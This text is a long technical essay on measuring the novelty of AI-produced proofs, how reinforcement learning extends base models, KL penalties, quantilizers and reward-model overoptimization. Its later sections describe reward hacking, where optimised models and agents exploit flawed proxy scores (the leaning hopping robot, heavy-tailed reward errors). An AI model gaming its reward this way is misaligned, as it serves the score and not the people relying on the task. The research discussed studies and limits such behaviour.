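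Their other score, Mahalanobis recoverability, measures whether a step is built like anything in Mathlib. It describes each step by features such as its size and the results it cites, and sorts the library into clusters by topic. It then measures how far the step lies from the centre of each cluster, allowing for how much that cluster varies in each direction. It converts each distance into the probability that an ordinary member of the cluster would lie at least as far out. The score, α₂, is the highest of these probabilities. For the rank–trace inequality it is 0.048, so the step is unusual even for the cluster it fits best.

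The combined score is the smaller of the two, and its surprisal is in nats, which use natural logarithms, instead of bits:

α = min(α₁, α₂) = min(0.913, 0.048) = 0.048

surprisal = −ln 0.048 ≈ 3.04 nats

The highest possible surprisal is 6.22 nats. Taking the minimum means a step counts as familiar only if it is both easy to rebuild and built in a typical way. Proof perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, with larger steps counting for more. Claude's proof has a perplexity of 388, and the maximum is 501.

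The low score of the rank–trace inequality is weaker evidence of novelty than Das and Banerjee suggest. They take it as independent confirmation that the inequality is the proof's new idea, but if all 2,399 steps were ordinary library material, we would expect up to about 115 of them to have a structural score as low as 0.048. On the combined scale, 1,992 steps in the proof are at the very bottom, so they all rank as more surprising than the inequality. The example does show that a step can arrange familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, but the score would not have led anyone to this step.

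### Why 96% of the proof is not new

The main figure in *Proof Perplexity* is an "invention fraction" of 95.78%, the share of the proof made up of steps with a combined score of 0.2 or less. This does not necessarily mean that almost all of the proof is original.

One of the steps it counts is von Neumann's trace inequality, which dates from 1937. It was not in Mathlib before this project, so it fails the rebuilding test and gets the lowest possible score, 0.002. Its structural score is an unremarkable 0.446, but the minimum rule uses only the lower of the two. As a result, a long-known theorem gets the highest possible surprisal, about twice that of the rank–trace inequality.

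Das and Banerjee consider using the geometric mean of the two scores, but this would not fix the problem. The 1937 theorem would score about 0.03 and the rank–trace inequality about 0.21. With the same threshold of 0.2, the old theorem would still count as surprising, but the new inequality no longer would.

The figure is also a share of size rather than of steps. By number, 2,032 of the 2,399 steps (85%) qualify. One of them has a listed size of about 3.08 billion, some 20 million times that of the rank–trace inequality, although its structural score is a typical 0.994. (The paper elsewhere gives the largest size in the proof as 68,703, which contradicts its tables.) The rebuilding formula adds to the problem by rewarding only shortening, so a step that is already as short as possible gets the minimum score even if a prover rebuilds it perfectly.

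No prover attempted the rebuilding either. Claude does not leave the kind of search record the method needs, so Das and Banerjee worked out the values from the finished Lean proof. They say that the fraction certifies what cannot be recovered from Mathlib and does not count new mathematical ideas. Read that way, the figure is reasonable, and it should fall as Mathlib grows.

Even a perfect score would apply only to this proof, not to the theorem. A month later, *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) reached the same bounds by another approach, and that proof could get quite a different score.

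### Counting the hints an expert would need

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician, suggests measuring a proof by how much help an expert would need to find it. The proposal appears in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026), by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, which discusses an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Gowers calls the measure "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts", after Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. His measure is the length of the shortest string of bits that would give experts enough hints to reconstruct the proof.

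An expert can always replace a hint of k bits by trying all 2ᵏ possibilities, so Gowers proposes something like

difficulty = 2ᵏ + t

where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof once the hints are in hand. Replacing a 10-bit hint takes about a thousand tries, but replacing a 30-bit hint takes about a billion. To keep the bits honest, Gowers imagines a book of standard hints in which the most generally useful ones have the shortest codes.

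For the unit distance result, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This might take one bit in the book, where the alternative is to look for a proof. But most experts believed the conjecture, so they would have learned much more from the hint. An expert who gave a counterexample a 5% chance would gain about 4.3 bits. The next hint would be to generalise Erdős's own construction, which uses a square grid. A third, suggested by the mathematician Will Sawin, is to try a sequence of number systems of increasing complexity while keeping certain quantities bounded. Sawin thought that even with this hint, the rest would probably not be just an exercise.

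The total seems "fairly short" to Gowers, even allowing for surprise, because much of what the proof needs was already in the literature. He guesses that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture of Erdős would need considerably more, since it relied on several ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He calls this comparison wild speculation and gives no number of bits for either proof.

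Nobody has yet turned the idea into a working measure, and its results would depend on the expert. Someone who knows combinatorics but little number theory would need more hints than Sawin would. It is also hard to judge in hindsight how much a hint would have helped. But this measure comes closer than the others to what people usually mean by an original idea, because new wording and old results missing from a library would score low. A result can also score low even if nobody had found it since Erdős posed the problem in 1946.

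An output can therefore be new by one measure and familiar by another, as the hospital plan probably would be. Its 50-token pieces would closely match existing writing about standby lists and overbooking, but a 500-token piece covering the whole scheme might match nothing. A panel of hospital managers might call the plan highly original even if an airline scheduler would not. An experienced planner could perhaps come up with it from the single hint "Treat operating slots like airline seats". None of these scores would change if the plan put rich patients at the back of the queue instead of people with insecure jobs and no car.

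## How a model trained on human text comes to exceed it

A base model can outperform the people whose writing it learned from, even though it imitates their mistakes too. Imitating many people can cancel out their individual mistakes, and the model can combine skills that no single writer combined. RL can improve it further, although researchers disagree about how much RL adds to what the base model could already do.

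### Averaging out errors

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small models on human chess games from the website Lichess. The models saw only the text of the games and learned to predict the next character, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Separate models learned from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. When the researchers made the models nearly always play their most probable move, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500.

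They changed the sampling temperature, τ. Before the software picks a token, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a temperature near 0 gives almost all the probability to the most likely token.

Suppose a model learns from three chess players, who specialise in the opening, the middlegame and the endgame. Every position offers four moves, one of which is best. Each player always finds the best move in their own phase and picks at random in the other two, so each finds it half the time overall. A model that imitates the three perfectly gives the best move, in every phase, a probability of

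(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) / 3 = 1/2

and gives each of the other moves 1/6. At a temperature of 1, the model is exactly as good as each player. At 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, and the best move's share rises to 75%. Near 0, the model always plays the best move. In effect it has held a vote, in which the specialist always backs the best move and the other two players split their votes evenly.

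Every move the model plays in this example is one that a specialist would certainly have played, so the model needs no new kind of move. But the whole game can still be new. If a game has ten moves in each phase, each player completes it without a mistake about once in a trillion games, while the model does so every time.

Voting only helps if people's mistakes differ. If all three players usually made the same mistake, the model would make it every time. This may be why the 1500 model did not exceed 1500. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose, which left less error to cancel out. Lowering the temperature helped only modestly on a typical move, raising the 1000 model's average estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. The gains were larger in a few positions. The model still chose the top move of Stockfish, a strong chess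 program, only 30% of the time.

Most positions after about move 15 occur only once in the data, so the model can't take a literal vote among the moves people played there and has to rely on what they did in similar positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Combining skills

Voting can't explain the hospital plan, because no crowd of planners has proposed that combination of practices. Researchers can more easily study how a model learns to combine skills if they invent the skills, because they then know what the model has already seen.

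Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. For example, if f removes repeated letters and g reverses a string, f("balloon") is "balon" and g(f("balloon")) is "nolab". They taught each function separately to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They then trained the model with RL on problems that nested two functions, rewarding only a correct final string. They tested it on problems using functions left out of the RL stage.

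After RL on single functions, the model's accuracy on problems that nested three functions was still near zero. RL on nested pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% for three functions and from 1% to 15% for four, although the model had never trained on nests that deep. Before RL, the model ignored the nesting in over half of its answers to three-function problems. After RL on pairs it never did, and its most common mistake was to apply a single function wrongly.

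Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own correct answers to the same problems, reached only 15% on pairs of functions and at most 2.6% on three, compared with 64% and 27% for RL. This may be because rejection fine-tuning discards failed attempts, while RL makes them less likely.

The habit of combining skills carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must make a target number from a few given numbers. RL on nested string functions raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, without any RL on Countdown. A model that had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

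Other studies are less encouraging. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on two mathematical skills separately seldom enabled models to solve problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), the model could solve each sub-problem on its own, but RL on chains of three to five sub-problems improved its performance only if it had already learned from some two-part examples.

These results may be compatible. Yuan and colleagues included pairs in their RL training, which their model could already solve occasionally, whereas a model that has never chained two steps will rarely complete five by chance. This suggests that RL can strengthen a model's tendency to combine skills, but that the model needs some early successes. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) therefore recommends training on multi-step tasks as well as isolated skills,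 and finds that multi-step training also improves the individual skills.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

RL with verifiable rewards doesn't need a human example of a good answer, but the model does have to produce a good answer now and then. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets a score of

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

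where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If one of eight attempts is correct, it scores about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. If all eight fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would produce a correct answer in fewer than 1% of such groups. Go programs that learn by playing against themselves don't have this difficulty, since every game has a winner.

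So RL may mostly make a model more reliable at things it could already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a probability p = 1% of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 1% with one attempt and about 92% with 256. Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n would include at least one correct attempt.

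A model can improve on pass@1 and get worse on pass@k for large k. Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time but B only 0.1%. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to about 45%, while its average pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to about 61%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They tested models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one run, RL raised pass@1 on test problems from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. That run didn't use a KL penalty, which discourages a model from departing from its base model, so the penalty can't have caused the decline.

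They also compared which problems the models could solve. Of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved just one that its starting model had not. Training on a stronger model's written reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

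Yue and colleagues conclude that RL selects reasoning the base model could already produce. They suggest this happens because there are vastly more possible texts than moves in Go. The base model guides the search towards sensible answers, and most attempts that differ greatly from its usual output are nonsense and earn no reward.

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k in mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at a problem would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rare correct answers and found at least one valid solution to most of the problems. Programming tests are much harder to pass by luck, and the results there were similar.

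Another part of their evidence is weaker. They measured the base model's perplexity on the RL-trained model's answers to two AIME problems. It was low, as it is for the answers most predictable to the base model, and they infer that the base model would be likely to write such answers. This doesn't follow, because an answer can be very predictable word by word and still be of a kind that the base model almost never writes. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it.

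### Evidence that RL can add abilities

*ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite, that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. In the run just described, longer training lowered pass@256, so duration alone is probably not enough to do this. *CoScale-RL* (2026) cites the ProRL result but still says it is hard to extend a model's abilities without a large set of worked examples.

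Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 700 trillion. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In their run on a 7-billion-parameter model, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

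Some individual problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. Some of these changes would happen by luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts fails all 256 about 77% of the time.

In a second, more convincing experiment, researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a scoring rule that penalises failures even without successes to compare them with. The model's pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On two larger tests, it only matched the base model or beat it by 0.2 points.

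The string functions give clearer evidence because the base model did poorly on the harder problems. When Yuan and colleagues nested five functions, the RL-trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On easy problems, the lead shrank as attempts increased, as in Yue and colleagues' results. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard problems could therefore hide a new skill. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a small model whose pretraining data the researchers knew completely. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts.

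The effect of RL also depends on the task and on earlier training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that models recall facts more reliably after RL, but that their lead over the original models narrows as the number of attempts approaches 256, so RL seems mainly to have made existing knowledge easier to reach. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), RL applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics problems. When the researchers first trained the same model on worked solutions, RL mainly made it more likely to give answers it could already produce.

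Part of this dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem even with unlimited attempts. But a base model gives every possible text some probability, so no ability would be new under ordinary sampling. The software often discards the least probable tokens at each step. Yue et al., Chen et al. and several other teams keep only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, so an answer that needs a discarded token is impossible in their tests. A practical definition therefore has to state the number of attempts and the sampling settings.

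### Replacing one token in 25

Pass@k measures how often a model succeeds, but not which of its choices led to success. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied those choices by changing a base model's text as the model generated it. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and a version they had trained with RL on mathematics problems. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, RL raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%.

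In their main experiment, both models read the same unfinished answer at every step. If they agreed on the likeliest next token, the software sampled a token from the base model. If they disagreed, it used the RL-trained model's choice. This happened at about 4% of positions, and the resulting hybrid scored 18.44%. The share of the gain it recovered is

(18.44 − 10.00) / (19.32 − 10.00) = 90.5%

with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. The researchers compared this with several simpler changes to the base model:

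| Method, on 120 AIME problems | pass@1 | Share of RL gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 0% |
| Base model, sharpened at selected positions | 9.84% | none |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at set points | 4.48% | none |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% |
| Hybrid with the RL-trained model's choices | 18.44% | 90.5% |
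| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 100% |

Sharpening makes whole answers that are already probable more probable. The researchers raised each answer's probability to the fourth power, so an answer twice as probable as another became 16 times as probable. If RL did only this, sharpening alone should have recovered most of RL's gain. Full sharpening didn't consistently improve results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and the version in the table, which sharpened only where the models seemed likely to differ, didn't help either.

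However, the sharpening method worked poorly on long answers. It raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the result may partly reflect a poor sampler. On MATH-500, an easier test, sharpening recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain for three models, while the hybrid recovered 87% to 107%. Sharpening therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of what RL does on easier problems.

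A few tokens can change so much because the model continues from each one. Suppose a base model has added up some cases and is about to give a total that counts some of them twice. It writes "So" and gives the wrong answer 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time it writes "Wait", and half of those times it then finds the mistake, so it succeeds 0.5% of the time. If another model supplies the word "Wait", the base model succeeds 50% of the time, even though it writes every other word itself. The study's hybrid produced similar moments. In one, "Wait" replaced the base model's choice just after a total, and the hybrid then checked for double-counting. The hybrid's answers averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the RL-trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248.

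When the researchers made the base model write "Wait" at set points, its score fell by more than half, probably because the word interrupted reasoning that was going well. In the hybrid's successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and under 3% were pauses or similar reflective words.

The 96% figure does not measure how much of the ability the base model already had. Four percent of an average answer is about 250 tokens, and many of the remaining tokens are presumably routine words and symbols that any competent model would produce. The RL-trained model also determines where to intervene and what to write there, which may be the hard parts.

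With 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, the RL-trained model 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. The hybrid's lead over the RL-trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The hybrid also runs both models at every step, so it uses more computation for the same number of attempts. Still, the result suggests that RL taught the model useful choices that don't show up in its own pass@256, because RL also made its answers less varied. Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't claim that RL created reasoning the base model could never have produced.

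### Larger models

Most of these experiments use models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial systems are probably much larger. Developers also train those systems on more varied tasks, often with tools. A larger base model might already be able to do most of what RL teaches, leaving RL less to add. But it would also occasionally solve harder problems, giving RL more successes to reinforce.

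Evidence from somewhat larger models is mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states flatly that RL does not expand a model's abilities, based on a 14-billion-parameter model whose pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, a difference of one problem out of 30. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that RL on pairs of linked problems helped models solve chains of three. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% accuracy this way, compared with 58.5% with ordinary RL, so at least the benefit of training on combinations isn't limited to very small models.

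*KARL* (2026) used RL to train a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, with roughly 100 billion parameters, to search through documents and answer questions. After three rounds of training, the model's best score in two attempts exceeded the original model's best in 16. *KARL* presents this as evidence of new abilities, but 16 attempts is too few to tell, because in Yue and colleagues' tests, base models often caught up with their RL-trained versions only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

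The distinction between reliability and ability also matters less as tasks get longer. Suppose a task has five steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the task once in 100,000 attempts, and even 256 attempts would give it only about a 0.3% chance of success. If RL on the separate steps raises each success rate to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time. It then regularly finishes a task that the base model almost never would, even though the base model could sometimes do each step.

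## How a KL penalty limits departure from the pretrained model

RL can make a once-rare kind of answer common. Many developers restrain this by charging the model for departing from its starting point, although some leave the charge out. They measure the departure with KL divergence, which appeared earlier as a gap between two totals of bits. For a policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is

KL(π || π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

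where the sum runs over every possible answer y to a prompt. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Because the average uses the new policy's probabilities, the expensive answers are those that the new policy often gives and the old one almost never gave.

### The objective and its solution

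In training with a KL penalty, developers try to maximise

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π || π₀)

where β is the price of each nat. The reference π₀ is usually the model as it stood when RL began. This may be the base model, but it is often a version that developers have already trained on example answers, so the penalty doesn't tie the model to human text directly.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why developers need something like this. Without the penalty, the best policy is to give the single highest-scoring text every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the best policy is spread over many texts. To find it, move the reward r(y) inside the logarithm:

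J(π) = −β × Σ π(y) × ln[π(y) / (π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β))]

The quantities π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, so divide them by their total, Z, to get a proper policy:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π || π\*)

Only the last term depends on π, and it vanishes exactly when π equals π\*. So π\* is the best policy.

The result is very sensitive to β. Suppose one answer scores 1 and another scores 0, and the starting model is a million times less likely to write the better one. With β = 0.1, the better answer gains a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and is still 45 times less likely than the other. Halving β to 0.05 raises the factor to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which makes the better answer 485 times more likely than the other.

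Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, in which the starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π\* is the posterior. For example, suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is inoffensive, and β is 1. If the starting model gives two answers equally often, and they have a 90% and a 10% chance of being inoffensive, then π\* gives them 90% and 10% of the time. This is the starting model's distribution, updated on the answer being inoffensive. Halving β counts the evidence twice, which changes the split to about 99% and 1%.

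On this reading, the trained model still predicts text, but on the assumption that the text is good. This is reassuring only if the reward is accurate, because updating on misleading evidence leads to wrong conclusions. In practice, training also only approximates π\*.

### How likely a rare event can become

An event is any set of answers, such as all plans that double-book operating slots. Suppose the starting model gives the event a probability p and the trained model gives it q. For an answer inside the event, π(y) is q times the answer's probability given the event, and π₀(y) is p times the corresponding figure. The logarithm of their ratio therefore splits into ln(q/p) and a term comparing the two policies within the event. Doing the same for answers outside the event, and averaging, gives

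KL(π || π₀) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + q × (KL within the event) + (1 − q) × (KL outside it)

The last two terms can't be negative, so the first two can't add up to more than the total. This sets a ceiling on q for any given KL budget, meaning a limit on the total:

| Probability under the starting model | Ceiling with 0.1 nats | Ceiling with 1 nat | Ceiling with 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
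| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.26% | 2.4% | 23% |

A KL penalty does little to stop rare events from becoming common, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of an event's rarity. If an event has probability p under the pretrained model, making it certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/p), which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event and only 46 nats for an event of probability 10⁻²⁰.

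The main theorem in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) concerns starting models that merely imitate trusted people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues also observe that a KL constraint keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if the base policy makes them unlikely. The table suggests that this holds only if the KL budget is small compared with ln(1/p). Even a budget of 0.1 nats would let a one-in-a-million event become 12,000 times as common.

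These are upper limits rather than predictions, since a model reaches them only if nearly all of its departure goes into one event. A KL penalty also implies a limit on the KL itself. The starting model has zero penalty, so any model that does at least as well on the penalized objective has a KL of at most its gain in reward divided by β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL is at most 10 nats. The exact optimum, π\*, is safer than that figure suggests because it can't make any answer more than e¹⁰ times as probable, so a one-in-a-million event would stay at or below about 2.2%. But training may not reach the exact optimum, and many learned rewards have no fixed range.

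The total KL also grows with the length of the text because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the KL over a whole sequence is the expected sum of the KLs at each step. A KL of 0.01 nats per token is tiny, about enough to turn a 50:50 choice between two words into 57:43. Over 10,000 tokens it adds up to 100 nats, enough to make certain an event that started with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

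The KL divergence also doesn't have to be spread evenly across tokens. In the earlier example, making the base model write "Wait" every time instead of 1% of the time adds 4.6 nats at a single token and makes a correct answer 100 times as likely.

### Capping the gain of each answer

In best-of-n sampling, software generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. This departs from the original model without any training. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score below a given one. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while for the best of n it has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning answers gives

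KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For 1,000 samples, this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though researchers had long treated it as exact. If a model has two possible answers and gives them equally often, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is close to the true KL when the same answer rarely comes up twice, as with most long texts.

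Choosing the best of 60,000 samples from the pretrained model gives a policy with a KL divergence of about 10 nats from that model. In principle, a policy with that divergence could produce an event that is one-in-a-million under the pretrained model up to 76% of the time. But best-of-60,000 sampling can't produce the event more than about 6% of the time, because usually none of the samples contains it. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore give a rare event very different probabilities.

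Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2015 to build a cap of this kind into an agent's way of choosing. Taylor's quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to D. With f = 1%, an action can become at most 100 times as likely as before. So if Q is the quantilizer's distribution and c(a) is any cost that is never negative,

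Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/f) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of relying on the base distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times. This holds even for harms the designers forgot to include in the utility function. If people's own plans seriously harmed one patient in 10,000 on average, a quantilizer choosing from the top 1% of those plans would seriously harm at most one in 100 on average.

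The Alignment Forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that penalising the average logarithm of the probability ratio, as the KL penalty does, leads to the exponential reweighting of π\*, while penalising the logarithm of the *largest* ratio leads to a quantilizer. Only the quantilizer caps the ratio at a level that doesn't depend on how high the scores go.

The cap restricts good new plans as much as bad ones. If people would think of a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, the top-1% quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10 million. The guarantee also weakens with repetition, since over ten separate decisions a particular sequence of actions could become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely.

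Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee on overall performance also fails if actions can have unlimited benefits that the score leaves out. These benefits might offset hidden harms in people's ordinary behaviour, but selecting by score could remove the benefits while keeping the harms.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with misleading scores. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel forward without falling. Agents trained to maximise the score did badly at the real aim in all three games, and quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better. But quantilizers did substantially better than plain imitation of the demonstrations only in the hopping game, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The likely reason, given in *when to use quantilization*,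 is that quantilizing is worthwhile only if fairly common actions score much better than average.

### True reward rises and then falls

How much departure is too much depends on the quality of the reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They labelled pairs of answers with this model, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, and optimised language models against the proxies.

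The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

RL: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. The best-of-n formula peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, so at four times the KL of the peak, the whole gain is gone. For RL, the corresponding figure is e², or about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

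Using larger proxy models and training them on more comparisons reduced the problem, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher score than a smaller one, but its score peaked at nearly the same KL. RL reached a much higher KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so the same KL can reflect different amounts of optimisation under the two methods.

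Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall on its own. As with the optimizer's curse, choosing answers with high scores partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. If the errors are well behaved, this makes the true gain smaller than expected but doesn't reverse it. Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This problem comes directly from new outputs, because the prompts can stay the same while the answers move to where the reward model is unreliable.

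Adding an explicit KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so it helped no more than stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets the finding to mean that stopping at a KL threshold is itself an implicit penalty. The amount of departure therefore seems to matter more than how developers limit it. The experiment also doesn't account for people misjudging answers, because it treats the gold model's scores as correct by definition.

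### Later measurements and theory

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between answers. When the models summarised Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, quality rose and then fell as KL increased. With loose KL constraints, the models often performed best after only a quarter of the training data. The RL formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so there is probably little reason to rely on the exact formula. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger language models were less prone to this decline in quality.

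*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reproduces the pattern in a model with only five possible outputs, where everything can be calculated exactly. As optimisation increases, true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67, then falls to 0.40. With a different faulty proxy, true reward falls from the start. For best-of-n, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which true reward has at most one turning point.

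Whether a KL limit helps also depends on how extreme the reward's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true utility plus an error. If both have light tails (very large values are extremely rare), the error is independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty lets true utility grow without limit. If the error has heavy tails, a policy can make its average proxy reward arbitrarily high by occasionally choosing an output with an enormous error. It can do this with almost no increase in KL divergence and no gain in true utility.

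Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both appeared to have light tails. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸² under the language model, yet changing the model to produce it 1% of the time would have added only 13.35 nats of KL divergence. This would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, because the sequence's score was fairly ordinary.

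Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, bound the benefit of departing from the pretrained model. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a KL budget of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). Ten nats allow a gain of at most 4.5 standard deviations, and doubling that takes 40 nats. The number of human comparisons, M, sets a second ceiling, which grows roughly as √ln M. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score tracked √ln M closely, although ln M fitted nearly as well. Under either fit, developers need far more human judgements to justify a moderately larger KL budget.

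### KL counts improbability, not meaning

These limits apply equally to changes of wording and changes of plan. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to use either of two phrasings at each of 100 points in an answer. Training it to always use the more formal one produces a KL divergence of 100 × ln 2, or 69 nats, without changing the substance of the answer. If the same model would propose the hospital's overbooking scheme once in 10,000 requests, training it to propose the scheme every time, with the same variety of wordings as before, produces a divergence of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Over a 1,000-token plan, that averages less than 0.01 nats per token.

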